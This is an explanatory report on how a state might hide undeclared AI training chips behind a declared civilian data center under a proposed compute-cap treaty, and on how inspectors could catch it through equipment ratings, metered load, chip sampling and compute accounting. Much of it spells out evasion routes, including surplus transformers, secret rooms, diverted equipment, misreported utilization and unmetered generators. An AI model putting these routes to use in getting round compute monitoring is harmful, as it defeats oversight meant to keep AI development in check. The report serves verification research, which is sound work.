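# Oversized civilian data centers as cover for undeclared AI training, and how inspectors could detect them

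## What it means to hide a training cluster inside a declared data center

AI developers train their largest models in data centers, on thousands of specialized chips that often run for months. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the computing used in a single training run, and each state would want proof that the others were complying. A state could cheat by building a civilian data center with more power and cooling than its declared computers need, then using the surplus to run an undeclared cluster of AI chips. No such agreement is in force, so the scheme remains hypothetical.

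### Why agreements would cap training and register data centers

The proposals measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the lowest cap. MIRI wants development toward superintelligence to stop. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Its authors would rather limit what a model can do, but they use computing as a proxy because nobody can predict a model's abilities with confidence before training. They set the cap below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten,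 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name caps, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The size at which a cluster matters depends on how long its owner is willing to wait. Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 operations a second. At that peak rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, 1,000 in about 12 days, and 16 in two years. Real runs would take longer because working clusters fall short of the peak rate. The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents and requires larger ones to be in facilities that the state has declared. Within 120 days, each state must hand over a register of these larger clusters that lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. States must then update it at least every 90 days.

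Data centers are easier to control this way than scattered devices. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), regulation of AI in data centers could become verifiable within a few years with serious effort, while detailed rules on mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

The MIRI draft's register would cover AI chips rather than all data centers, so an ordinary cloud site without such chips would never appear on it. To compare such a site's equipment with its purpose, inspectors would need a broader agreement under which operators of large civilian sites also report what they run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered asking states to report every data center above about 5 MW. They counted hundreds or thousands of such sites, some of them running classified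 government networks, and cited an estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI.

### The scheme and its two variants

To hide a training cluster behind a declared data center, a state or company declares a project as cloud, government or commercial computing and orders infrastructure for more load than it reports. The undeclared cluster uses the excess capacity. It may be on the declared site, in space that the declaration omits or describes as something else. Alternatively, the declared project serves mainly as the buyer, and some of the equipment goes to another location to power a cluster there.

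In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for inspectors, setting one goal for finding undeclared clusters inside known data centers and another for finding standalone clusters. A cluster built with equipment diverted from a declared project belongs in the second group, although, unlike an ordinary secret site, it leaves purchase orders in that project's name. Baker and colleagues also reason that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so strong checks on one type of cluster help little if the other goes unwatched.

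The boundary of a site depends partly on how it is defined. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart). By that definition, an electrical transformer moved to a building 8 km away would still be on the site, but a treaty that declared each building separately would count the move as a diversion.

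Both variants differ from a wholly secret site, which has no civilian explanation for its purchases or its power use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) uses the term "dark compute" for undeclared facilities and examines whether states could place them under the sea. On land, Scher and colleagues expect large facilities to be detectable from their transmission lines, substations and waste heat. Inspectors could then visit any building with an anomalous power draw, and might check every aluminum smelter to confirm that none had become a data center. An inspector who finds rows of AI servers in a smelter has found a violation, but a declared data center is expected to have racks, chillers and a substation, so the inspector has to show that there are too many of them.

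A violator who hides a training cluster inside a declared data center puts it where inspectors have access. The nuclear record suggests that this can be a serious disadvantage. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that inspections built around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although the weapons programs behind them all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. Remote methods have the opposite weakness. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that satellites and other national intelligence can spot large AI infrastructure and unusual patterns in energy use and hardware imports, but lists concerted concealment among their limits.

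### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage, through a grid connection with an agreed maximum load. Transformers lower the voltage in steps. Switchboards, which are cabinets of circuit breakers, split the supply into circuits and cut off any that develop a fault. During an outage, batteries carry the load for the first minutes, until diesel generators have started. Cables or overhead bars take the power to the racks, the metal frames that hold the servers. Almost all the electricity that the chips draw turns into heat. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the racks, and chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors.

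Each part of a data center's power and cooling systems must have enough capacity for the equipment that depends on it. A site with spare transformer capacity but no spare cooling cannot run more chips for long, so an inspector who finds a surplus of one kind of equipment should check whether the others match it.

To see what counts as a surplus, suppose an operator declares servers, network gear and storage with a peak power draw of 10 MW, called the IT load. Cooling and conversion losses take another 3 MW, so the site draws 13 MW. The ratio of total power to IT load, here 1.3, is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE).

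The operator buys transformers with a nameplate rating, the maximum load the manufacturer certifies, of 5 MW each. (Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes, treated here as megawatts.) Three transformers can carry the declared equipment's peak load of 13 MW, and the operator buys a fourth in case one fails, which engineers call N+1 redundancy. The four have a combined rating of 20 MW, but their firm capacity, the load they can carry with one unit in reserve, is 15 MW. Surplus capacity is firm capacity minus the declared equipment's peak load. Here it is 2 MW, and it exists only because the transformers come in steps of 5 MW. A more cautious operator, perhaps a bank, might install a full duplicate set (2N redundancy), which means six transformers with a combined rating of 30 MW and the same 15 MW of firm capacity.

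A violator could instead order five transformers for the same declared 10 MW. With one in reserve, the firm capacity is 20 MW and the surplus is 7 MW. At a PUE of 1.3, this surplus supports 5.4 MW of IT load, enough for about 5,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten allow roughly 1 kW per chip, while Scher and Thiergart allow slightly more, at 6 MW for 5,000 chips. At the peak rate that Scher and colleagues use, 5,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under two and a half days.

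The violator has bought 25 MW of transformers and the honest bank has bought 30 MW. Inspectors therefore can't learn much from total ratings until they know how much redundancy the operator claims and can check whether the spare units are idle. An operator who accepts the risk of an outage can put load on the spares, and a transformer's rating plate doesn't show whether it is a spare.

### The need for chips

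Besides spare power, a violator must either have AI chips that no register lists or misreport what the declared chips do. Scher and Thiergart judge that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips each, "if they have the chips to begin with."

There may well be enough unreported chips to fill a hidden cluster. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, and conclude that on the order of a million chips remain unaccounted for, a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The first estimate reflects what outside researchers could not trace, and the second is a broad guess, so neither measures how many chips are being concealed.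 But even the low end of the smuggling estimate is 20 times the size of the cluster in the example.

Misreporting requires no hidden hardware. An operator can list every chip correctly, declare that the chips answer users' queries, and train a prohibited model on them. The cluster then needs no surplus transformers or chillers, so counting equipment will not expose it. Baker and colleagues address this problem with compute accounting, which adds up the verified uses of the declared chips to show that too little capacity is left for a violation. An operator could also remove chips from the accounts by reporting them as broken or surplus, so the MIRI draft treats such chips as working until the treaty body has certified their destruction.

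Scher and Thiergart recommend chips as inspectors' main target because small clusters are hard to find from outside, chips are closer to what an agreement regulates, and fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter to the supply. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work repeats the advice. Baker and colleagues also prefer to account for computing, because electricity has so many other uses. These are good reasons to treat power and cooling as secondary evidence. Power and cooling are also useful as a separate check, because a chip missing from the register still draws current and gives off heat.

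The amount of power to look for is shrinking, though. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year, and that chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. Together, these trends would cut the power needed for a given capability almost fivefold a year. A violator stuck with older, smuggled chips would benefit only from the better algorithms, but after a year could still do with 2 MW what had taken 6 MW. That 2 MW is the same surplus that the honest operator in the example acquired by rounding up.

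### Three quantities to compare

Inspectors can get different information from each of three comparisons: the operator's declared compute with the ratings of the equipment suppliers delivered, the declared compute with the metered load, and the equipment ratings with the metered load.

If deliveries of power equipment exceed what the declaration requires, someone may be preparing for an undeclared load, on the site or elsewhere. This sign can appear early, since the equipment has to be in place before the chips can run. It is also the easiest sign to explain innocently, as redundancy or preparation for expected growth.

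If the metered load exceeds what the declared work should have consumed, undeclared computers may be running, or the declared ones may be doing more work than reported.

If a data center has received more equipment than its power load accounts for, some of that equipment is idle, in reserve or no longer on site. Inspectors can count the units on the floor to find out whether any have left. A load higher than the delivered equipment could draw suggests that a supplier is missing from the records.

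The example site gives the following figures, in megawatts, if every declared server runs at its peak. The diverted transformer is the violator's fifth.

| Case | Declared IT load | Transformers delivered | Highest metered load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest site, N+1 | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| Honest site, 2N | 10 | 30 | 13 |
| Undeclared cluster on the site | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| One transformer diverted elsewhere | 10 | 25 | 13 |
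| Declared chips on undeclared training | 10 | 20 | 13 |

The last case matches the first in every column, so inspectors cannot use these three numbers to detect it at peak load. Diversion changes only the deliveries, and by less than an honest operator's choice of 2N redundancy does. The other location needs its own power supply, which the meters at the declared site will not record.

The cluster on the site stands out most clearly, at 7 MW above the expected load, but only because the example assumes every declared server runs at full power. If the declared work draws 6 MW less than its peak, the same cluster raises the total to 14 MW, barely above the declared maximum. Inspectors therefore need an hourly estimate of what the declared work should have consumed, which they cannot get from the servers' peak rating. They also need the PUE, because an error of 0.1 in that ratio shifts the expected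 load of a 10 MW site by 1 MW, about the draw of 1,000 H100s. A single meter at the grid connection is not enough because it measures the chillers and servers together, but separate meters on the circuits that feed the racks would measure the IT load directly. To check the declaration itself, outsiders can estimate a site's IT power capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes.

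## What the proposed verification schemes say about compute hidden at declared sites

Researchers have worked out only one of the three comparisons in any detail, the one between declared compute and metered load. They discuss deliveries of power and cooling equipment only briefly. They focus mostly on chips, and their schemes for counting chips show what a check on equipment would have to add.

### Hiding places and countermeasures

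Baker assumes an agreement under which states report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. Under it, states may keep data center-quality chips only in data centers and in production, storage or destruction facilities, except for short periods in transit. Baker then describes where an operator could hide undeclared chips at a declared data center and suggests ways to find them.

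| Hiding place | How inspectors could find the chips |
|---|---|
| Declared server rooms | Count the chips and examine the identifiers of a selection |
| Areas reported as free of chips | Look, use equipment that detects chips, and leave cameras running |
| Secret rooms | Verify the building's design, watch for construction with on-site sensors and satellites |
| Wherever inspectors are not looking at the time | Post inspectors at the exits of rooms and of the site, and check what leaves |

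Chips in declared server rooms are the easiest to find. Inspectors compare the number of chips with the declaration, then check the identifiers on some of them in case the operator has replaced declared chips with undeclared ones.

Inspectors can look for secret rooms through design information verification, a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. States must give the IAEA floor plans and other design information. Its inspectors check this information by eye, with simple measuring tools and against satellite images, and sometimes use instruments that can detect an altered room or an underground room nearby. They visit during and after construction. Baker and colleagues describe the nuclear version as a search for hidden rooms and piping, but mention only rooms when they apply it to data centers. A hidden cluster also needs cables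 and cooling, so inspectors who have the plans should trace every large circuit and pipe to the room it serves.

An operator might also move chips out of one room while inspectors are in another. Baker proposes guarding the exits and often sending inspectors at short notice and at random times. Nuclear inspections have also moved to shorter notice. States that accept the IAEA's stricter rules, known as an Additional Protocol, must admit inspectors to declared facilities within two hours, instead of the 24 allowed under the earlier rules. An operator could remove some servers in two hours, but could hardly remove the switchboards, cables and chillers that supported them.

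Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable, partly because similar methods have worked in nuclear arms control, although Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon under an earlier, weaker form of inspection. Baker judges that the parts of the system covering chip factories, chips that leave declared sites, the destruction of old chips, and tampering could catch an attempted violation at least 90% of the time. Baker does not include the searches for hidden chips at declared sites in this group.

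The parts that Baker rates highly also depend on every chip having been recorded at some point, so that hiding one would require removing it from a declared factory or site. A chip smuggled before the agreement began would never have been recorded.

### How many chips inspectors must check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. Suppose that they can reach N chips, of which M are undeclared. A chip picked at random is legitimate with probability 1 − M/N, and n independent picks are all legitimate with probability (1 − M/N)^n. Inspectors who want a probability p of finding at least one undeclared chip set this expression equal to 1 − p and solve for n. Baker multiplies the result by F, the number of times a year that they must repeat the checks:

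Checks per year = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

The formula allows the same chip to come up twice, which slightly overstates the work.

If a site has 30,000 declared chips and 10,000 undeclared ones, all in rooms that inspectors can enter, a quarter of the accessible chips are undeclared. Eight random checks have just under a 90% chance of finding at least one undeclared chip, nine have a 92.5% chance, and 17 have more than a 99% chance. The number of checks needed depends on the undeclared share rather than the size of the site, and it rises as that share falls. With 1,000 undeclared chips alongside the same 30,000 declared ones, inspectors need 71 checks for a 90% chance. With 100, they need 692.

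How inspectors draw the sample matters as much as its size. In one type of inspection that Baker describes, they pick identifiers from the register and ask the operator to produce those chips. This catches declared chips that have gone missing but not undeclared chips, which are not in the register. To find undeclared chips, inspectors have to pick positions on the floor, such as the third server in the twentieth rack, and check whether the chip there is in the register. They also have to spread their picks over the site, because the chips in a rack are probably all declared or all undeclared, so checking nine from one rack is closer to one check than to nine.

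Baker uses the formula to estimate how many checks would be needed worldwide. The estimate assumes 2.5 billion chips, far above current production, and a violator who needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. A 90% chance of detection would then require between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year. By Baker's rough count, the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its nuclear inventories, about a quarter of the upper figure.

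The assumption that a violation lasts a year does not fit a cap as low as the MIRI draft's, which 10,000 H100s could exceed within days. An annual visit could still find the chips, because they usually stay in place after a run. But if a violator could bring them in for a month and then remove them, inspectors would have to visit monthly and make 108 checks a year at the example site instead of nine.

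Sampling also fails if the operator keeps the 10,000 undeclared chips in a room that the floor plan omits and inspectors never enter. The inspectors then draw only from the 30,000 declared chips, so M is zero, and the formula has no solution because the logarithm of 1 is zero. They could read all 30,000 identifiers and find nothing wrong.

If inspectors instead have a 50% chance of finding a hidden room, nine checks across all the rooms they know about give an overall detection probability of about 46%, and no amount of extra sampling can raise it above 50%. After the first few dozen checks, they would gain more by searching for hidden rooms than by sampling further. A large circuit or a chiller that serves no declared load could be a sign that such a room exists.

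### Accounting for the declared chips

Baker and colleagues distinguish a cluster, which is computing equipment, from a data center, which is the facility that houses it. One data center can therefore contain both a declared cluster and an undeclared one, and inspectors need different methods for the two. They use compute accounting for declared clusters. To rule out undeclared clusters, they trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, or rely on servers that run only approved work.

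In Scher and Thiergart's version of compute accounting, the operator keeps a registry of what its chips have done. Inspectors verify the entries, for example by re-running parts of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart concede that, under most ways of classifying the work, it is hard to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

One difficulty is that declared and actual operations can differ. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP but actually performs 1.5 × 10^25. A formula from Baker and colleagues shows how such a gap could escape notice:

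Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak rate that it achieves on useful work. Developers commonly reach about 50% in training. At that level an H100 performs 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6 million chip-hours and 1.5 × 10^25 takes 8.3 million. If an operator declares 10^25 FLOP and inspectors count 8.3 million active chip-hours, 2.7 million are unexplained. The operator can reply that its chips ran at only 33% utilization, at which the declared training would also take 8.3 million chip-hours.

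The operator's reply is plausible, because utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume efficient use and credit the operator with only 5.6 million chip-hours. An honest operator with poorly tuned software would then fail the test, so they suggest inspectors could help such operators reach the assumed efficiency.

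Honest operators may also perform more operations than their model needs, because repeating a calculation can be faster than fetching its result from memory. Baker and colleagues therefore consider estimating the total number of operations from measurements such as power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that power readings alone only weakly constrain how much computation could be hidden.

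Inspectors could instead restrict what the declared chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during training. An operator who declared that the chips were for answering queries could not easily combine them for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not access to the operator's code.

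None of these methods detects chips that the declaration leaves out. To measure the declared chips, Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the distribution units that feed each server, or at a finer or coarser level. These meters would miss power drawn on any circuit that the inspectors don't know about. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues say that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could check the measured power draw against the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat emissions. This is the closest they come to comparing equipment with load, and they do not estimate how large a mismatch inspectors could detect.

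Some civilian sites might never reach this stage, because Scher and Thiergart would exclude data centers that cannot support large training runs, such as those without AI chips and perhaps those with only a few. They would confirm the exclusions through self-reports and physical inspections. An operator who hides a cluster in a supposedly ordinary cloud site is in effect claiming such an exclusion, so inspectors would have to repeat their visits for the check to remain useful.

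Smaller sites are also a concern, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several locations. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Baker and colleagues add that a violator could split undeclared work between declared and hidden chips, keeping each part below the level that inspectors look for. They suggest allowing a margin, for example by setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the overall limit.

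### Chips that no one has traced

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can control chips in monitored facilities and track new chips from the few factories that make them, even if the cap on training falls. They think the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail.

Their confidence about monitored facilities rests partly on a last resort. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator switches them off and inspectors verify that they stay off. If doubts remain, the whole facility shuts down. This works for chips that inspectors know about. Nobody monitors an undeclared cluster at a declared site, so it belongs with the hard problem of finding hidden compute. A shutdown could still help expose it, because any large load left on the meter after the declared chips were off would need an explanation. A cluster running on its own unmetered generators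 would not show up this way.

The figures Koopmanschap and Barten use support their view that hidden chips are the harder problem. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data, or 22%, to an owning company. About 1.12 million of these are attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners, both smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research would still leave roughly a million chips untraced, or 5% of the 20.2 million, though their estimate is a judgment rather than a count.

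Records of who owns a chip may not show where it is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. Its project covered only large sites that outsiders can verify from public sources, and inspectors with legal access would locate many more chips. But a company with well-documented purchases could still keep some of its chips in an unreported room.

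A million chips would fill 200 clusters of 5,000. There is no evidence that anyone has assembled them that way, and some of their owners are probably small firms with nothing to hide. More important for inspectors, tracking new production does not cover chips sold before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if no new chips can escape tracking, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when states join. In that case, checking power and cooling equipment would be most valuable during the first round of declarations. At their allowance of about 1 kW per chip, a million chips in use would draw about 1 GW before cooling, wherever they were.

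### Purchases of power and cooling equipment

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight published proposals into 34 categories. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations, and five include monitoring of power consumption. No category covers purchases of power or cooling equipment, though Koopmanschap and Barten list sales records, without specifying the goods, among the sources that could help locate a facility. They group similar measures together, so someone may have proposed tracking these purchases even though the idea has no category of its own.

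In one of the eight proposals, Baker and colleagues write that data center suppliers' public statements and private documentation could help reveal hidden AI data centers, because these facilities need many specialized components besides chips. They don't say which components to track or how. They list supplier information and design information verification among 15 supplementary methods that they consider too narrow or too easy to circumvent to be sufficient alone.

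Baker and colleagues argue that even a weak check can be useful if avoiding it exposes the violator to a stronger one. A state that built under the sea to escape satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees could report it. An oversized transformer order for a declared site could have a similar effect, because engineers who size or install the transformers and know the declared load may wonder what the extra units are for. Baker and colleagues count construction crews and suppliers' staff among the people who could report some violations.

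Baker gives the idea one bullet point, listed under undeclared data centers, which recommends monitoring the procurement of equipment for building and operating data centers. The countermeasures for declared sites do not mention procurement, and Baker's closing overview assigns procurement monitoring to facilities further up the supply chain. As written, the recommendation could help find equipment diverted from a declared project to a secret site, but it does not cover a hidden cluster on the declared site itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions unusual patterns in hardware imports, which is even broader.

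None of these papers states how much capacity relative to the declared load should raise suspicion or how often honest operators would exceed that level, and none tests the method on real purchase records.

Nuclear agreements do offer precedents for monitoring purchases. Intelligence agencies track trade in nuclear-related goods, and the 2015 agreement with Iran required Iran to report a wide range of such purchases to an oversight body. Baker also explains why detailed reports are useful even when they are false. A rival must know about many bases to disprove a state's national missile total, but a single inspection can be enough to disprove the figure reported for one base. The same reasoning favors declarations that list transformers and chillers site by site.

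The IAEA found one such false account in Syria. Between 2002 and 2006, the Syrian atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite. Syria later told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor. The IAEA could spot the problem because the documents contradicted Syria's explanation. If an operator ordered too many transformers for a data center, the shipping documents would correctly list their use as a data center. Only the quantity could reveal the problem, so inspectors need to know how much equipment the declared load requires.

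## Calculating how many chips a delivery of power and cooling equipment could support

Inspectors can use delivery records, rating plates and site plans to work out how much power and cooling equipment a declared load requires and how many more chips the rest could support. None of the proposals described above sets out this calculation. The closest is a method that Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, in which inspectors predict a data center's power draw from the number and type of its chips and compare the prediction with the actual draw. Inspectors can make the same prediction for a delivery and compare it with the load the equipment could carry, even if the site isn't running.

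The calculation has six steps:

1. Convert the transformer ratings to megawatts.
2. Take out the units held in reserve.
3. Find the level of the power chain that can carry the least.
4. Check whether the cooling equipment can remove that much heat, and use the lower figure.
5. Subtract the peak load of the declared equipment.
6. Divide what remains by the power that one more chip needs.

Steps 1 to 4 give the IT capacity, the largest IT load that the site can support with its reserve units idle. The last two steps are then:

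Surplus = IT capacity − declared peak IT load

Extra chips = surplus / IT power per chip

### Usable capacity

The invented site below has received enough equipment for about 100 MW of IT load. The equipment includes the backup batteries, called uninterruptible power supplies (UPS).

| Equipment | Delivered | In reserve | Firm capacity | IT load supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation transformers | 3 of 75 MVA | 1 | 142 MW | 110 MW |
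| Main switchboards | 44 of 3 MW | 4 | 120 MW | 108 MW |
| UPS units | 60 of 2 MW | 10 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Chillers | 84 of 400 tons | 9 | 30,000 tons | 106 MW |

Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), the product of voltage and current. Some of the current does no useful work, so inspectors multiply the rating by the power factor, the share that does. At a power factor of 0.95, two 75 MVA transformers can deliver 142 MW. Cooling and conversion losses use part of that, leaving about 110 MW for IT load at a PUE of 1.3.

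Designers usually leave a margin below a transformer's rating. Computer power supplies draw current in pulses, which heats a transformer more than a smooth current would, and ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, lists manufacturers' guidance to allow for this. An anonymous online guide, *Transformer Sizing for Data Centers (UPS, Redundancy and Harmonics)*, works through an example for a small site with a load of 778 kVA. A 25% safety margin and a further allowance for the extra heating raise the requirement to 1,080 kVA. The next standard size is 1,250 kVA, and the site needs two transformers so that either can carry the full load. An honest operator would therefore buy 2,500 kVA of capacity, 3.2 times the load. Even one transformer alone has 1.6 times the capacity the load needs. The guide is weak evidence of normal practice, but its example shows how ordinary allowances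 can combine to produce a large surplus. Inspectors should ask for the operator's own sizing calculation.

Inspectors also need to know how the units are grouped, because a spare usually covers only its own group. The 60 UPS units in the table form ten groups of six, each with one spare.

Electricity passes through a transformer, a switchboard and a UPS in turn, so adding their ratings counts the same megawatt three times. The power equipment in the table has a combined rating of about 466 MW, but the site can support only 100 MW of IT load. Adding up the ratings at a single level, such as the panels that feed the racks, can also overstate what a site could run. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Meta's AI data centers, these panels often have a higher combined rating than the switchboard above them, which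 gives engineers more choice about where to put racks.

Inspectors should calculate the capacity of each branch separately. A unit's capacity is its own rating or the combined capacity of the units it feeds, whichever is smaller. Suppose one half of a site has 40 MW of transformers and 60 MW of switchboards, and the other half has 60 MW of transformers and 40 MW of switchboards. Both totals are 100 MW, but each half can carry only 40 MW, so the site can carry 80 MW.

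Power equipment can briefly exceed its rating. According to Ardestani and colleagues, one of Meta's rack panels may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes, but it trips within a minute at a 40% overload. A training run lasts for days, so the rating is close to a true limit on the power available for it.

UPS capacity is a less reliable limit, because an operator could run a hidden cluster without batteries and accept that an outage would interrupt the training. If inspectors ignore the UPS units in the table, the ceiling rises from 100 MW to 106 MW, the limit set by the chillers.

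The level with the least capacity limits what the site itself can run, but it doesn't show whether equipment went elsewhere. If the operator had received six transformers instead of three, the UPS units would still hold the site to 100 MW, but the three extra transformers could be supplying a cluster somewhere else. To look for diversion, inspectors have to compare deliveries with the site's needs at every level.

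### Cooling as a check

Engineers measure cooling capacity in tons of refrigeration. One ton removes heat at about 3.5 kW, so removing 1 MW of heat takes about 284 tons, and cooling 100 MW of IT load takes about 28,400. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the air-cooled chillers used at smaller sites have capacities of a few hundred tons each. A 400-ton chiller can remove about 1.4 MW of heat, roughly the amount produced by 1,000 H100s and their supporting equipment.

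This check is useful because the cooling equipment often comes from different suppliers than the electrical equipment, and an operator would have to falsify both sets of records in the same proportion. It does not work at sites like the Meta cluster that Ardestani and colleagues describe, which has no chilled water supply from the building. Its liquid-cooled racks pass their heat to neighboring cooling racks, which release it into the hall's air, so inspectors would have to calculate how much heat the building's fans can carry away.

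### Power per chip

An H100 can draw 700 W, but the rest of its server, the network switches, storage and cooling also use power. Published figures for the total range from 1.0 to 1.6 kW per chip, mostly because they include different equipment. Epoch AI separates power use into four nested levels: the chips, the servers that hold them, all IT equipment, and the whole facility.

Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kW per chip, while Scher and Thiergart give 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW each. Both figures are based on Nvidia's data sheet for its eight-chip H100 server, so the difference appears to be rounding. Scher and Thiergart also round to 1 kW each elsewhere in their report, where they equate 1,000 H100s with 1 MW.

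*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) multiplies the chip's 700 W by 2.03 to cover the other IT equipment, which gives 1.42 kW. It then multiplies by a PUE of 1.10 to 1.14 for specialized AI facilities, for a total of about 1.6 kW. Epoch AI, which now maintains the paper's dataset, has since lowered the 2.03 multiplier to 1.82, which gives 1.27 kW before cooling. The 2.03 and 1.82 figures both come from Nvidia's specifications for the same server.

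Ardestani and colleagues report that 108,000 H100s would fit in a 150 MW Meta data center, or 1.39 kW per chip. Meta budgets 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s, about 1.1 kW per chip. Most of the remaining power goes to the network, supporting servers, and 10 MW set aside for bringing the site into service. The 150 MW covers IT equipment only. The site has 60 main switchboards rated at about 3 MW each, and Meta has traditionally planned 2.5 MW of IT load on each one, for a total of 150 MW. The ratings add up to about 180 MW, so an inspector who treated them all as IT capacity would overestimate the site's capacity by about 21,600 H100s.

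| Source | kW per H100 | What it covers | H100s on 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 1.0 | Server, rounded down | 100,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.27 | IT equipment | 78,000 |
| Scher and Thiergart | 1.3 | Server | 77,000 |
| Ardestani and colleagues | 1.39 | IT equipment | 72,000 |
| Pilz and colleagues | 1.42 | IT equipment | 70,000 |
| Pilz and colleagues, with cooling | about 1.6 | Whole facility | about 63,000 |

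Four of these five sources rely on the specifications of one server, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Pilz and colleagues did compare their estimates with the power that owners reported, available for 15% of the systems in their dataset, and found a correlation of 0.97. The estimates therefore rise and fall with the reported figures, but a formula that ran 20% too high for every system would have the same correlation. Some owners also reported IT load, while others reported the power of the whole facility. Meta's number is a reasonable starting point for inspectors, since it allows separately for racks, network and supporting servers across a whole site. But it is a planning figure, because Meta installed GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip, at the site and gives the H100 numbers only for comparison. It also comes from a single company, and smaller sites may need more power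 per chip. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data center industry, reports that supporting infrastructure takes as little as 5% of total power at the best data centers and proportionally more at small ones.

Inspectors have to match the power-per-chip figure to the equipment whose rating they are using. Substation transformers also feed the chillers, so their ratings need a figure that includes cooling. For UPS units that feed only the servers, the figure should cover only IT equipment.

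### Thirty thousand declared chips

The site in the table is hypothetical. Its operator declares 30,000 H100s, which need about 42 MW at Meta's figure of 1.39 kW per chip. The equipment supports 100 MW of IT load, which leaves about 58 MW, enough for 42,000 more H100s.

With the other estimates for IT equipment, the surplus is between 40,000 and 48,000 chips. The rounded figure of 1.0 kW per chip raises it to 70,000, because it lowers the estimated power use of the declared chips and lets the remaining power support more chips. A bigger uncertainty is whether the 100 MW also has to supply the cooling. Epoch AI finds that total facility power at large AI data centers is 20 to 50% above IT power. At 20%, 83 MW would remain for IT equipment and the surplus would fall to 30,000 chips, while at 50% it would fall to 18,000.

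How long a hidden cluster needs to reach a cap is the cap divided by the number of chips, the peak rate of each and the utilization:

Time = cap / (chips × 10^15 × utilization)

A utilization of 35% is below the 50% that developers commonly reach in training, which allows for a secret operator with a poorly tuned system. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the MIRI draft has a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25, and Aguirre proposes 10^27, as do Miotti and colleagues.

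| Cap (FLOP) | Time for 42,000 H100s | H100s needed to reach the cap in 90 days | IT load of those H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 19 hours | 370 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^25 | 8 days | 3,700 | 5 MW |
| 10^27 | 2.2 years | 370,000 | 510 MW |

The last column shows how much the usefulness of an equipment check depends on the cap. Inspectors will not find half a megawatt by comparing ratings at a 100 MW site, where a single transformer may be rated at 75 MVA. Five megawatts would be hard to distinguish from rounding in the ratings. A violator trying to pass 10^27 FLOP within three months would need about five times the capacity of the whole site, which inspectors could hardly miss.

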